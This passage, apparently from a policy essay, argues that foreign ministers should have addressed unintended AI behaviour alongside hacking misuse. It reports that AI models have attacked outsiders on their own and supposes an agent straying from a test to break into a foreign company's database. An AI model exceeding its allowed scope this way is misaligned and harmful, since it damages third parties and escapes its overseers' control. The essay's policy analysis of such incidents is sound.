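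The ministers had good reason to stress hacking. North Korean hackers had just stolen billions of dollars, while the models in the British tests caused no known harm and were running without their normal safeguards. Foreign ministries can also act against misuse.

But the ministers appear to have left out unintended behaviour, and the evidence doesn't justify that. By November the public knew far more about models attacking outsiders on their own than about models helping anyone build a weapon. Two companies and a government institute had described such attacks, and Anthropic had published the full transcript of one. The ministers had a stronger case for including unintended behaviour than for including radiological weapons as a precaution.

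The incidents are also partly a matter for diplomats. If an AI agent strays from a test in one country and breaks into a company's database in another, the company may mistake it for a hostile state's hacker. The company's government could then accuse the wrong country unless the people running the test came forward quickly.
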